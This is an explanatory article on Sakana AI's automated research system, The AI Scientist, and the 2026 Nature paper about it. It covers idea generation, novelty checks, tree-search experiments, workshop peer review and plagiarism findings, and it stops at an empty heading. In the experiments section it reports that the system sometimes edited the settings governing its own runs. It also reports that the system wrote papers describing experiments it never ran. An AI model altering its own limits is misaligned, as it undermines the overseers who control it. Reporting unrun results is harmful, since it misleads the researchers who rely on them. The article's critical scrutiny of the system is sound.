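# The AI Scientist: Sakana AI's automated research system and its 2026 Nature paper

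## What Nature published, and what the system wrote

The AI Scientist is a software system that takes a topic in machine learning and produces a complete research paper about it. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with researchers at the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia (UBC) and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. The system runs on language models that other companies trained, the same kind of model that powers ChatGPT. It uses them to generate a research idea, write and run the code for the experiments, write up the results and review the finished paper.

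On 25 March 2026 Nature published *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), which was written by the people who built the system. It describes the software and reports how they tested it. The best-known paper that the system itself wrote is a separate, much shorter one, "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization". It reports that a method for training neural networks failed to help. In early 2025 the team submitted it to a workshop, a small meeting attached to a conference, where reviewers scored it 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. The team then withdrew it, as they had agreed with the organizers beforehand.

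Human researchers, not The AI Scientist, wrote the research paper in Nature. The publicity makes this easy to miss. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) has the word "publication" in its title, although the workshop never published the system's paper. Someone who hears a year later that The AI Scientist is "in Nature" could reasonably conclude that the journal printed machine-written research. Nature's referees assessed the researchers' claims about their system, while the workshop's reviewers assessed a few pages the system had written about neural networks, and applied a far lower standard. A good score at the workshop is not evidence that the system could write an article for Nature.

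### The authors and their ties to Sakana AI

Chris Lu, Cong Lu, Robert Tjarko Lange and Yutaro Yamada contributed equally to the Nature article. Their co-authors are Shengran Hu, Jakob Foerster, David Ha and Jeff Clune. Nature received the manuscript on 8 July 2025 and accepted it on 11 February 2026. The newest language models tested in the article came out around mid-2025, and other models had overtaken them well before the end of 2026.

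David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded Sakana AI in 2023. The name is Japanese for "fish". In a talk that Sakana AI (2026) published, Ha explained that he sees intelligence in the school of fish rather than in the single fish, so the company has put much of its work into combining models. It had raised $200 million by the time Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) examined the first version of the system in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*. In October 2026 the company announced that it would also start training language models from scratch, and it hopes to release a small first one in spring 2027. A few months earlier it had opened a laboratory for "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that do the research that makes AI systems better. It counts The AI Scientist among the work that led to the laboratory, and therefore has a large stake in the claim that such a system works.

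Six of the article's eight authors (both Lus, Lange, Yamada, Hu and Ha) are employees of Sakana AI or consultants for it. Clune, the principal investigator, is a professor at UBC and is also affiliated with the Vector Institute and Google DeepMind. According to the article's statement of competing interests, Google DeepMind has no connection to the project and Sakana AI does not pay Clune. UBC reviewed and approved these arrangements under its conflict-of-interest policies. Foerster declared no competing interests. The project's funding came from Schmidt Futures, the Canadian research council NSERC, the Vector Institute, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme and a private donor.

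UBC's Behavioural Research Ethics Board also separately reviewed and approved the workshop experiment, because the workshop's reviewers were in effect human subjects. This review covered how the team treated those people, and the conflict-of-interest review covered money and employment. Neither was meant to check whether the scientific claims were right.

The ties to the company matter most where the authors graded the system's output themselves. The article's contributions list names five people who evaluated or validated generated papers (Lange, Yamada, Cong Lu, Hu and Clune), and four of the five work for Sakana AI or advise it. Even so, they concluded that none of the three papers they had submitted was good enough for a main conference. They have released the code and the three papers, so outsiders can check that judgement.

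### Some machine-learning terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It assigns a probability to every possible token, then software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this can produce an essay or a computer program. An agent is a language model set up to take actions and respond to the results. For example, if the model writes a program, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output or error message as new text, which the model can use to write a corrected version. The AI Scientist consists largely of many such exchanges in a planned order.

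Most of the system's papers, including the workshop paper, are about training neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. In a training run, a program shows the network examples, computes a number called the loss that measures how wrong its answers are, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The workshop paper's experiments trained an LSTM, an older type of network for handling sequences, on computer-generated arithmetic expressions. They added a new term to the loss that penalized large changes in the network's internal representation from one symbol to the next. The hypothesis was that this penalty would help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts, an ability called compositional generalization. The penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes made training worse.

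Hyperparameters are the settings that the experimenter chooses before a run starts, such as the learning rate (how large each adjustment is), the number of passes through the data and, in this example, the weight of the extra term. A poor choice can make a good method look useless, and a useless method can seem good when compared with a badly tuned one, so careful experimenters tune hyperparameters before drawing conclusions.

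A test set is a collection of examples that the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only to measure the result. If the same examples are in both the training and test sets, a network can score well by memorizing them instead of learning. In their technical report on the second version of the system, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) found that about 57% of the data in the workshop paper overlapped between the two sets. None of the reviewers had mentioned this in the published reviews. An ablation removes or changes one component of a method and keeps everything else the same, to measure how much that component contributed. Because training involves chance, researchers normally repeat it with different random seeds (starting points for the random numbers) and report the average and the spread.

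### Conferences, workshops and review scores

In most sciences the important papers appear in journals, but in machine learning the most prestigious venues are a few large annual conferences, including the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). ICLR (2025) reported 11,603 submissions and 18,325 reviewers for that year's meeting, and nearly every paper received at least three reviews.

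A reviewer at ICLR lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses, gives it a score and recommends acceptance or rejection. The authors can then respond and revise the paper during about two weeks of discussion, after which reviewers may change their minds. In 2025 the average score rose from 4.78 to 5.14 over this period. An area chair, an experienced researcher who oversees a batch of papers, makes the final recommendation, so good scores make acceptance likely but not certain. Under ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines*, the area chair writes a meta-review that summarizes the reviews and discussion and gives reasons for the recommendation. The area chair may add their own view, and must meet with the reviewers about any borderline paper.

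Workshops run alongside the main conference, with their own organizers and peer review. They exist for early or unusual work, and many conference papers start out as workshop papers. ICLR 2025 had 40 workshops. The AI Scientist's paper went to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), which collects cases where deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, failed to work as people had hoped. In its call for papers, the workshop set a deadline of 6 February 2025 and promised decisions by 5 March. Reviewing was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. On the workshop's scale, a 6 meant "marginally above acceptance threshold" and a 7 meant "good paper, accept". These scores are not directly comparable with those at the main conference, because reviewers mark a paper against what they expect at their own venue.

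When Sakana AI wrote that the paper "passed" peer review, it meant that the average score was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold. The organizers knew the team would withdraw the paper, so they never wrote a meta-review. Sakana AI acknowledged that the organizers could in theory have rejected the paper at that stage, but they later told the team they would very likely have accepted it.

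The ICBINB workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. The main ICLR conference accepted 32% that year, or 3,704 papers, and 27.4% in 2026, or 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions. At the workshop's rate, three ordinary submissions would bring about two acceptances on average. The team submitted three papers by The AI Scientist, and one was accepted. Three papers are far too few to estimate how often the system would succeed, but they give no reason to think that it did better than the typical human author at that workshop. The announcement from UBC's computer science department, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, describes only the paper that scored well.

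ICLR's rules for its 2025 reviewers let people use language models as a general-purpose tool but did not allow a language model to be an author, so a paper with no human author had no ordinary route into the conference. The team got permission from ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organizers before submitting anything. They also decided in advance to withdraw any accepted paper, because they did not want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules for machine-written work.

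### Why machine learning, and how the system works in outline

Lu and colleagues chose machine learning because its experiments typically take place entirely on a computer, so a system that can write and run code can carry them out without a laboratory. A biologist may need cells, equipment and several months to test an idea. Feedback also comes quickly in machine learning. The second version of the system limits each experiment to an hour and usually takes between several hours and a little over 15 to finish a paper. Many standard datasets are free to download with a single line of code.

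Machine learning also suited the project because ICLR, a conference in the field, publishes its decisions on rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Lu and colleagues needed this record to test whether software could judge papers as people do. The choice of field also limits what the results can show. They come from small computational experiments, and using the same approach in automated chemistry laboratories, as the Nature article suggests, is still a proposal.

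A run of The AI Scientist has four phases. In the first, a person names an area of machine learning, and a language model generates research ideas, each with a title, a rationale and a plan for experiments. The system searches the literature and discards ideas too close to earlier work. In the second phase, it writes the code, runs the experiments, plots the results and keeps notes. In the third, it turns the notes and plots into a paper, section by section, and looks up other papers to cite. In the fourth, the Automated Reviewer, also built on a language model, scores the paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. The sequence can run without human help, but people can also step in after each phase to pick the most promising work, as the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) explains. The team did this for the papers it sent to the workshop.

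The system has existed in two main versions, and a successor followed in the autumn of 2026:

- August 2024: Sakana AI and its partners release the template-based version, which starts from working code that a person supplies.
- March and April 2025: Sakana AI announces the workshop scores, and Yamada and colleagues publish their report on the template-free version, which writes its own starting code and searches over many experiments.
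- March 2026: Nature publishes the human authors' article, which covers both versions.
- October 2026: Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), present a successor that researchers can use as an assistant or leave to run by itself.

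## Generating research ideas and checking that they are new

A person starts the template-based version by supplying a small working experiment, a description of the topic and one or two example ideas, such as varying the batch size (how many examples the network processes before each adjustment). The language model then proposes about 50 more ideas, one after another. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the preprint that introduced the system, includes the prompts and the ideas from one run.

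Each request to the model contains the topic description, the code and an archive of every idea so far. The prompt describes the model as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who must propose an idea that can be tested with the code provided and no extra data. The model writes out its reasoning, then fills in a record with a title, an experimental plan and ratings from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. In the Nature article, the record also includes a summary of the core hypothesis. The idea joins the archive after up to three rounds of revision.

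### The archive and open-endedness

The idea of keeping an archive comes from research on open-endedness, which studies processes that keep producing new things, as biological evolution does. An ordinary optimization program tries to improve the best solution found so far, whereas an open-ended algorithm keeps a varied collection, because something that looks mediocre now may lead to something good later. It alters items from the collection and adds the results. Jeff Clune, one of the article's senior authors, co-wrote a 2015 paper on an algorithm of this kind. In The AI Scientist, the language model makes the alterations. It reads the archive and writes a variation or extension of its contents.

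The system could also add the review scores of finished papers to the archive, to show the model which ideas had worked. In the 2024 experiments the team skipped this and generated all the ideas first, which let them run more work in parallel. They saw no drop in the average review score, but the model was building on its own untested proposals, so the process lacked the selection that drives evolution.

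Showing the model its earlier ideas did not always keep it from repeating them. The published run is about grokking, where a network suddenly starts getting unseen examples right long after it has memorized its training data. Idea 19 in that run was to look for "critical periods" by raising the learning rate tenfold for 100 steps at chosen moments, and idea 32 was to look for "critical learning periods" by raising it fivefold for 100 steps. The team also found that separate runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas.

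### The novelty check

The template-based version next compares each idea with the literature through Semantic Scholar, a free online database of scientific papers. The model receives the idea with an instruction to be "a harsh critic for novelty". It writes a search query, and the software returns the top ten results with their abstracts. The model can try another query or give its verdict. It has at most ten rounds, so it sees at most 100 abstracts, and it is never shown a full paper. If it finds a paper that overlaps significantly with the idea, it is supposed to answer "not novel", and the system discards ideas that receive this verdict.

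Lu and colleagues write that the system discards ideas with "high semantic similarity" to existing work, but the prompts in the 2024 preprint contain no similarity score or threshold. The system uses the same model to propose an idea and to judge whether it overlaps too much with existing work.

The team ran this check with four models on three topics. The table shows how many ideas each model classified as novel, out of all the ideas in the run. The totals include the examples people supplied.

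| Model | Diffusion models | Language models | Grokking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 of 51 | 50 of 52 | 47 of 51 | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 41 of 51 | 44 of 52 | 51 of 51 | 88% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 42 of 51 | 37 of 52 | 46 of 51 | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31 of 51 | 41 of 52 | 36 of 51 | 70% |

Claude's ideas may have been newer than Llama's, or Claude may have been a more lenient judge. The numbers are consistent with either explanation, and the team cautions that the models are hard to compare because each assessed its own ideas.

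### Searching while forming the idea

The template-free version has no starting code to vary. Yamada and colleagues wanted it to begin at a more abstract level, as a researcher does when writing a grant proposal. They prompted it to propose research that starts from a simple question or observation and that an academic laboratory has the resources to carry out.

At each turn the model either sends a query to Semantic Scholar or finalizes its idea. It is prompted to search at least once before finalizing. The results go back to the model with a request to reconsider the proposal's quality, novelty and feasibility, so an earlier paper can lead the model to revise the idea as well as drop it. The model also receives its previous proposals and must offer something different.

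The finished record contains a title, a short hypothesis, a paragraph on related work, an abstract, a list of experiments and a list of risks, but no self-assigned scores. The published prompt does not call for a separate verdict on novelty, so the model chooses when to stop searching after that first search. Lu and colleagues use OpenAI's o3 for this step.

### The idea behind the workshop paper

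Yamada and colleagues picked the idea that became the workshop paper from about forty ideas and published its full record. It was titled "Enhancing Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks via Compositional Regularization". The regularization was an extra penalty in the loss, applied whenever the network's representations departed from "expected compositional structures", which the record doesn't define. The hypothesis was that this penalty would improve generalization by making the network represent its input as a combination of parts.

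The model's plan was to test this first on SCAN and COGS, two benchmarks that researchers built to test how well networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a series of actions, and in COGS it translates English sentences into logical formulas. The next tests would use more realistic tasks, translating between human languages (the IWSLT dataset) and turning questions about US geography into formal queries (GeoQuery). The plan also included examining the network's internal representations, varying the strength of the penalty and comparing the method with rival approaches.

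Instead of the four datasets, the finished paper used only generated arithmetic expressions such as 3+4, with 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The undefined "structures" became the penalty on changes from one symbol to the next. The system varied the strength of the penalty but dropped the comparison with rival approaches.

This was a much weaker test, partly because the task was simpler. SCAN and COGS also have test sets with particular combinations held back from training, whereas the arithmetic code that Yamada and colleagues reproduce picks two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator at random. Addition and multiplication give only 162 possible expressions, so 1,000 random training examples will include nearly all of them. Almost no test examples can then be new combinations, so the experiment could hardly test the hypothesis in the record. The team's estimate of a 57% overlap seems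 to count each repeated test expression only once. If all 200 test examples were counted, the overlap would be close to 100%.

The record's claim to novelty is also doubtful. It cites one earlier study and describes the use of explicit regularization terms for this purpose as the subject of "limited research". But the finished paper cites "Consistency regularization training for compositional generalization", a 2023 paper by Yin and colleagues. Although the two methods may differ, a proposal on this subject should have discussed the 2023 paper. Either the search at the idea stage missed it or the model left it out.

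### Generous scores and missed papers

The template-based prompt instructs the model to be "cautious and realistic" when rating its ideas. In the grokking run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 40 of its first 42 ideas a 9 for interestingness and the other two an 8, which is too uniform to help choose between them. The team acknowledges that the models tend to overrate interestingness, novelty and feasibility.

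Claude's feasibility scores were a poor guide to whether its ideas would get through their experiments. It gave most of its grokking ideas an 8 or 9, but only 25 of the 47 that passed the novelty check got through. Its novelty scores were no more reliable. Claude gave a 9 to an idea about grokking and "double descent", another known phenomenon in deep learning, and then rejected it after searching the literature.

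A search can also fail because the earlier work uses different words. Idea 16 in the same run proposed removing the smallest weights from a network and retraining the rest from their original starting values. This is the procedure behind the "lottery ticket hypothesis", a well-known idea in machine learning, but that name does not appear in the record, and the idea passed the novelty check. Idea 20, "Lottery Tickets in Grokking", proposed much the same procedure and failed the check. The preprint does not include the searches, so the name may not be the reason. But the prompt includes the advice that a query works best if the model can recall a paper's exact title or authors, which it cannot do for a paper it does not know.

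*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more thorough search. Its checker gathers a broad set of papers by matching keywords and short passages of text, then reranks them to find the ones closest to the idea. A language model then judges whether the idea is new.

### Evidence of unattributed reuse

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested how often AI-generated research repeats earlier work without credit. They had 13 experts examine 50 documents. Ten were the papers that The AI Scientist's team had showcased in 2024. The other 40 were research proposals from a system by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who had published four of them as examples. Gupta and Pruthi generated the remaining 36 with the system's code.

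Si and his colleagues had earlier found that experts rated their system's proposals as more novel than human ones, but those experts were not looking for copying. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume that each document copied earlier work and to search for the source. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted a 4 or 5 as plagiarism only after the researchers who wrote the earlier work had confirmed the match.

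By this standard, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) were plagiarized. The count rises to 18 (36%) if it includes cases where the original authors could not be reached. Of The AI Scientist's ten papers, two received a 5 and one received a 4, and all three were confirmed.

One of the two was "DualDiff", a paper about diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. It combines two noise-removing networks with learned weights and adds a "diversity loss" to make them specialize. Gupta and Pruthi matched each main component to "Switch Diffusion Transformer", a paper by Park and colleagues from earlier in 2024. They judged the weighting mechanism identical and the diversity loss closely analogous to a loss in the earlier paper. The AI Scientist had missed that paper both when checking the idea and in up to 20 further rounds of citation searches. Its creators had singled out DualDiff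 as a "radically different take" on an idea from another of the system's papers.

Gupta and Pruthi also tested automated checks on disguised versions of 480 existing papers, which they had GPT-4o write. When a language model received a copy and its original together, it recognized about 89% of the pairs. When models had to search for the original through Semantic Scholar, much as The AI Scientist does, GPT-4o caught 68.5% of the copies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 51.3%. So the main difficulty is finding the earlier paper. The researchers allowed only five rounds of searching, half of The AI Scientist's limit, which may have lowered these results. But each copy came from a single paper, which should make it easier to trace than an idea assembled from several. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies they gave it.

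The 24% figure may be too high because the experts were told to expect plagiarism, which may have led them to see it. In four cases the original authors lowered a score by two points or more, though they may also be quick to recognize their own work in someone else's. Most importantly, the experts did not examine any human-written papers in the same way, so the study cannot show that AI systems reuse ideas more often than people do. It also cannot show whether a model reproduced a method from its training data or arrived at it independently, though the paper needed to credit Park and colleagues in either case. Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate is probably higher than 24%, because their experts had limited time to search.

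The evidence on The AI Scientist itself is three papers out of ten, all from the template-based version and all chosen by its creators as highlights. That is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but enough to show that serious cases can pass the novelty check. Gupta and Pruthi did not test the template-free version. In the Nature article, Lu and colleagues list reusing others' ideas without proper credit among the risks of automated paper writing, but the main reference list does not include Gupta and Pruthi's study.

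## Running the experiments: from a fixed plan to a tree search

Once an idea passes the novelty check, The AI Scientist writes and runs code to test it. The template-based and template-free versions differ most at this step. The template-based version runs a short series of experiments, each building on the one before. The template-free version tries dozens of variants and can return to an earlier one when a later one fails.

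### Five experiments in a row

In the template-based version, the code template a person supplies also includes a plotting script and a blank paper outline. The team prepared three templates for the 2024 preprint. The diffusion template trains a model to generate points that form two-dimensional shapes, including a dinosaur. The language template trains a small model on Shakespeare's works and two other collections of text. The grokking template trains a network on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The team kept all three small because it had limited computing power.

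The system edits the code through Aider, an open-source coding assistant that programmers normally use to add features to existing programs, fix bugs or reorganize code. Aider sends the request and the files to a language model and applies the changes the model writes. With the leading models of 2024, Aider could solve 18.9% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from software projects.

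Aider starts by writing a list of experiments for the idea. It edits the code for the first one, and the software runs it with a two-hour limit. If the program crashes or runs out of time, Aider receives the error message and tries to fix the code, up to four times per experiment. When a run succeeds, Aider receives the results, takes notes on them, revises the plan and edits the code for the next experiment. The series ends after at most five experiments.

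The notes, measurements and plots go into what Lu and colleagues call an experimental journal. A language model retains nothing between requests unless the software includes it in the new request, so the journal acts as the project's memory. After the last experiment, Aider edits the plotting script to make the figures and adds a note describing each one. The 2024 version could not process images, so it could not detect anything odd in a plot that was not obvious from the numbers.

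The repair loop could fix simple faults. The team had forgotten to create the results folder in the grokking template, and every run that produced a paper had found and fixed this error. But the 2024 version also sometimes edited the settings that governed its own runs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also describes this behavior. The team recommends isolating the system from the rest of the computer, restricting its internet access and limiting its storage.

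### Why a fixed sequence gives shallow results

The preprint closely examines one paper about diffusion models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed splitting the noise-removing network into two branches, one for the overall shape and one for local detail, with learned weights to balance them. It wrote the new network and, after disappointing early results, redesigned the part that sets the weights. The final version reduced a standard measure of error by 12.8% on the dinosaur data.

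The team was impressed but doubted the paper's explanation. The improvement might have come from the network's resemblance to a "mixture of experts", a common design in which different parts of the network specialize in different inputs. To test this, the system would have needed to run more experiments, such as a comparison with a single-branch network of the same total size. The five-experiment limit left little room for them.

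The preprint describes this as a general problem. Because it runs so few experiments, the system struggles to compare methods fairly, with network size, computation or running time held equal. A method can then look better just because it makes the network bigger. The team suspected this had happened in another of its showcased papers, whose method added a "style adapter" to each layer of a language model.

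Running the experiments in sequence adds to the difficulty because each change builds on the code from the previous experiment, so a poor decision in the second carries over into the third, fourth and fifth. The system also never compares two ways of continuing from the same point. Yamada and colleagues found that this often led to "short-sighted experimentation".

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, a study from outside the team, measured how much code the system added in each round. For an idea about when to stop training, the system began with a program of 6,260 characters and added 392 in the first round, 4 in the second and none in the last three. This count can miss small but important edits, such as changing a 2 to a 3, but it suggests that the system did nearly all its programming in the first round and at most adjusted settings after that.

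### Four stages, each with a stopping rule

The template-free version does not use Aider. Its experiment progress manager takes each project through four stages, modelled on how researchers move from a first feasibility test to a detailed analysis. Each stage has its own tree search, in which each node is an experiment. The table lists the stopping rules and node limits given in the 2025 report by Yamada and colleagues. The Nature article gives the same stopping rules.

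| Stage | What the system does | When the stage ends | Maximum nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Writes a minimal version of the experiment | A basic prototype has run successfully | 21 |
| 2. Hyperparameter tuning | Adjusts settings such as the learning rate | Training curves have levelled off and the code has run on at least two datasets | 12 |
| 3. Main research agenda | Runs the experiments that test the idea | The computing budget has run out | 12 |
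| 4. Ablations | Removes or changes components to see which ones matter | The computing budget has run out | 12 |

This makes a maximum of 57 nodes, compared with five experiments in the template-based version. The system first prompts the model to write a simple working baseline and leave improvements for later. It does the tuning before the main experiments so that it has a solid baseline to compare the new method with.

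The second stopping rule requires judgement, because training curves rarely go completely flat. According to *[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, a blog post that goes through the published code, the software prompts for a verdict on whether the stage is complete, the reasoning behind it, and a list of any criteria not yet met.

In Stage 3, the system also suggests making the experiments more complex if they finish much faster than the time allowed. This is a sensible but weak precaution against trivial tests. The workshop paper came from a system with this check, yet the paper's experiments still used expressions as short as 3+4.

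The system can download datasets from Hugging Face, a public repository of models and data. The prompt lists ten example datasets, and the model writes the code to load the ones it selects. People can also store other datasets on the computer and add instructions for using them. The team had to do this for one of the three workshop submissions, a paper on detecting crop pests in photographs. The system could not reliably find and download real-world data of this kind, so the team fetched a dataset by hand and cut it to a tenth of its size to speed up the experiments.

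### One node, from plan to label

Lu and colleagues describe a setup in which, at each node, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, OpenAI's o3 critiques it and OpenAI's GPT-4o examines the plots. The workshop papers came from an earlier setup, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code and GPT-4o gave the feedback.

A node begins with a plan for one experiment and a Python program to carry it out, both written by Claude. The software runs the program immediately, for up to an hour. If the program crashes, the software saves the error message, labels the node "buggy" and stops work on it for now.

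If the program finishes, it should have saved its measurements to files, as the prompt requires. These include the loss at each point in training and the results on data kept out of training. The system then writes a second program that reads the files and draws plots. Because the measurements are saved separately from the plots, a later step can redraw a figure without repeating the experiment.

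The software then sends the plots to GPT-4o, used here as a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images as well as text), and prompts it to critique them as a scientist would. GPT-4o might point out a missing legend, nonsensical axes or, if the experiment generates images, poor image quality. Any problem it reports also makes the node buggy, and the software saves the criticism for a later repair attempt. If the program runs and GPT-4o finds no problem with the plots, the node is "non-buggy".

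For each node, the software records the plan, both programs, any error message, the running time, the measurements, o3's critique of the code, the plots, GPT-4o's comments and the label. These records have much the same purpose as the template-based version's journal, which follows a single line of work, but the tree contains a separate record for every variant, including the failures.

The labels "buggy" and "non-buggy" are crude because they depend only on whether the code ran and whether the plots looked right. A good experiment with an unlabelled axis counts as buggy, just like a program that crashed on its first line, and a non-buggy node may still contain a serious error.

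### How the search chooses what to try next

Within a stage, the search works roughly as follows:

1. Write several first attempts at the experiment and run them in parallel.
2. Select several nodes to extend. With a fixed probability, pick a buggy node. Otherwise, pick the non-buggy node that a language model judges most promising.
3. Create a new node from each selected one. If the original was buggy, try to repair it. If not, try to improve it.
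4. Run the new nodes in parallel, label them and add them to the tree.
5. Go back to step 2 until the stage meets its stopping rule.
6. Have a language model choose the best node from the ends of the branches. This node becomes the starting point of the next stage.

Only stage 1 needs the first step, because each later stage starts from the node that won the stage before it.

The program chooses among non-buggy nodes by best-first search, which means it always extends the most promising candidate found so far, wherever it is in the tree. If an attempted improvement makes things worse, the search can return to the older node and branch from it again. A bad change therefore usually wastes only one node, whereas in the template-based version it could spoil the rest of the project.

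The fixed probability of choosing a buggy node lets the search try to repair some failures without spending its whole budget on them. Experiments often fail for trivial reasons, such as a misspelled variable or two arrays of different lengths, so extending only the nodes that worked would mean abandoning good ideas because of small mistakes. But if the search always tried to repair failures, it could use up its budget on a program that will never run.

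Running nodes in parallel makes a search of this size practical. The published code uses up to four workers by default, according to the blog post. If all 57 nodes took their full hour, the search would take more than two days with one worker and about 15 hours with four. Yamada and colleagues also set a limit of 15 hours for producing a whole paper.

The basic design comes from AIDE, a system that Zhengyao Jiang and colleagues described in 2025. AIDE also has a language model write programs, arranges them in a tree, and repairs some and refines others. It achieved the best results of its time on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. Each node has a single score, such as accuracy on validation data (examples set aside for comparing versions), which AIDE can use to rank its programs.

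Research is harder to score. An experiment showing that a popular method fails may be worth more than one that raises accuracy by half a percent, and two experiments on the same idea may measure different things. Yamada and colleagues kept AIDE's tree but divided the search into stages with different aims. They also had a language model compare the nodes, considering their measurements, how training progressed and the quality of the plots. This lets the search work on questions that have no single score, but the model's judgement limits how good its choices can be.

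### Nodes for tuning, ablations and repeat runs

Two of the four specialized kinds of node are hyperparameter nodes, which tune hyperparameters in stage 2, and ablation nodes, which run ablations in stage 4. For both, the system keeps a list of what it has already tried so that it doesn't repeat itself. If one of these nodes crashes, the system creates another to fix the error.

Replication nodes rerun their parent's experiment with different random seeds. Aggregation nodes combine the results of the replications, without running any experiments, and plot the average and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the results vary. After each stage, the manager repeats the winning experiment this way, three times by default in the published code.

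If a method did well only because of a lucky random seed, these three repeats will probably reveal it. However, the language model has already chosen the winner by then, and the losing nodes aren't rerun, so an unlucky run can eliminate a better method. Repeating a program also repeats any mistake in it. For example, the code behind the workshop paper would have produced heavily overlapping training and test sets with any seed.

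### A run on shortcut learning

The Nature article includes an annotated tree from one run, which was about shortcuts. A network takes a shortcut when it gets the right answer for the wrong reason. For instance, it might recognize cows by the grass around them and then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Networks often pick up such clues early in training because they are easy to learn. The system proposed slowing down learning in the parts of the network that pick them up, so that the network would have to rely on more reliable clues.

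The first node built a colour-biased version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In such a dataset, each digit usually appears in its own colour. If nearly all the 3s are red, the network can label red digits as 3s without learning their shape. Testing it on digits in other colours shows whether it relied on colour.

Several nodes then improved this experiment. One adjusted how strongly the method suppressed the fast-learning features and made the plots clearer. Another fixed a crash during training, made the shortcut more pronounced and added CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. This second dataset also made it possible for the project to meet the stopping rule for stage 2. Another node balanced the combinations of colour and digit, because some had no examples.

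The system later added Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Most of the waterbirds appear over water, so the background is the shortcut. One node changed how the images were split so that each group had the same share of the training and test sets. It also switched to a ResNet, a common type of image network, that was pretrained on other images. Another node fixed an error caused by putting image data into a table. The final ablations varied the length of a warm-up period, the strength of the penalty and how the penalty adapted during training.

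The system developed the experiment in a reasonable way, starting with a simple case where it controlled the shortcut, then moving on to photographs and finally varying the parts of its method. Five experiments in a row would hardly have been enough for all the repairs, let alone a third dataset. However, Lu and colleagues list CelebA and Waterbirds separately from the datasets that came through Hugging Face, which suggests that people had downloaded those two datasets for the system beforehand.

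The annotations also raise a question about the balancing step, which Lu and colleagues say applied to both the training set and the test set. A balanced test set is useful because it shows how the network does when colour is no help. But if every digit appears equally often in every colour during training, colour doesn't predict the digit and there is no shortcut to avoid. The node may only have made sure that no group was empty, which would be harmless. It would be hard to tell which happened from the system's own checks, since either program would run and could produce tidy plots.

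### Code that runs without testing the idea

Some experiments have clearly gone wrong in this way. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* describes one from the template-based version, about a form of cross-validation, a method that tests a model on several different divisions of the data. The plan was to compare values of 2, 3, 4 and 5 for a setting called e. The program ran, but it kept e at 2 throughout, so the results could not show what effect the setting had. In other cases the system wrote one flawed version of the same code after another and never got it to run, which wasted time but misled nobody.

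The diffusion paper with two branches had a similar fault. The code expanded each pair of coordinates into four numbers to give the second branch a more detailed view, but the next lines used only the first two, so the branch received no more numbers than before. The team found the mistake by reading the code. The system's automated review included a request for more detail about this step but did not identify the error.

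The template-free version makes similar mistakes. According to the workshop paper, its penalty acted on the network's hidden state, the running summary that an LSTM updates as it reads each symbol. Yamada and colleagues read the code and found that the penalty acted on the embeddings instead. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a symbol as it enters the network, and it is the same wherever the symbol appears. The penalty therefore pushed the numbers for neighbouring symbols, such as 3 and +, closer together. It did not act directly on how the network combined the symbols, which was the subject of the hypothesis.

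The system's second workshop submission studied how a network's confidence changes when some of its training labels are wrong. The paper reported that temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident predictions, brought only limited improvement. The system had written code for temperature scaling but never used it. Yamada and colleagues think the model writing the paper relied on the plans and the code, and failed to detect that the experiment had not been run.

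The search did correct another omission in that project. The plan called for both random wrong labels and ones that followed a pattern. The first version of the code did not distinguish between them, but a later version did. So the system can find mismatches between plan and code, but not reliably.

None of these faults makes a program crash, and a vision-language model is unlikely to see them in a plot. The critique from o3, which the system stores with each node, might catch some, but Lu and colleagues do not include it among the conditions for calling a node non-buggy. They list incorrect implementation of the main idea among the system's common failures. The independent tests address how often this happens.

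In 2024 the team suggested adding a reviewer to look for errors in the code, and advised people to check the code themselves before trusting any results. Human checks can also fail. When they chose papers for the workshop, one criterion was that the code correctly implemented the idea, but the team still submitted the papers on the arithmetic penalty and on wrong labels.

### The choice of a winner

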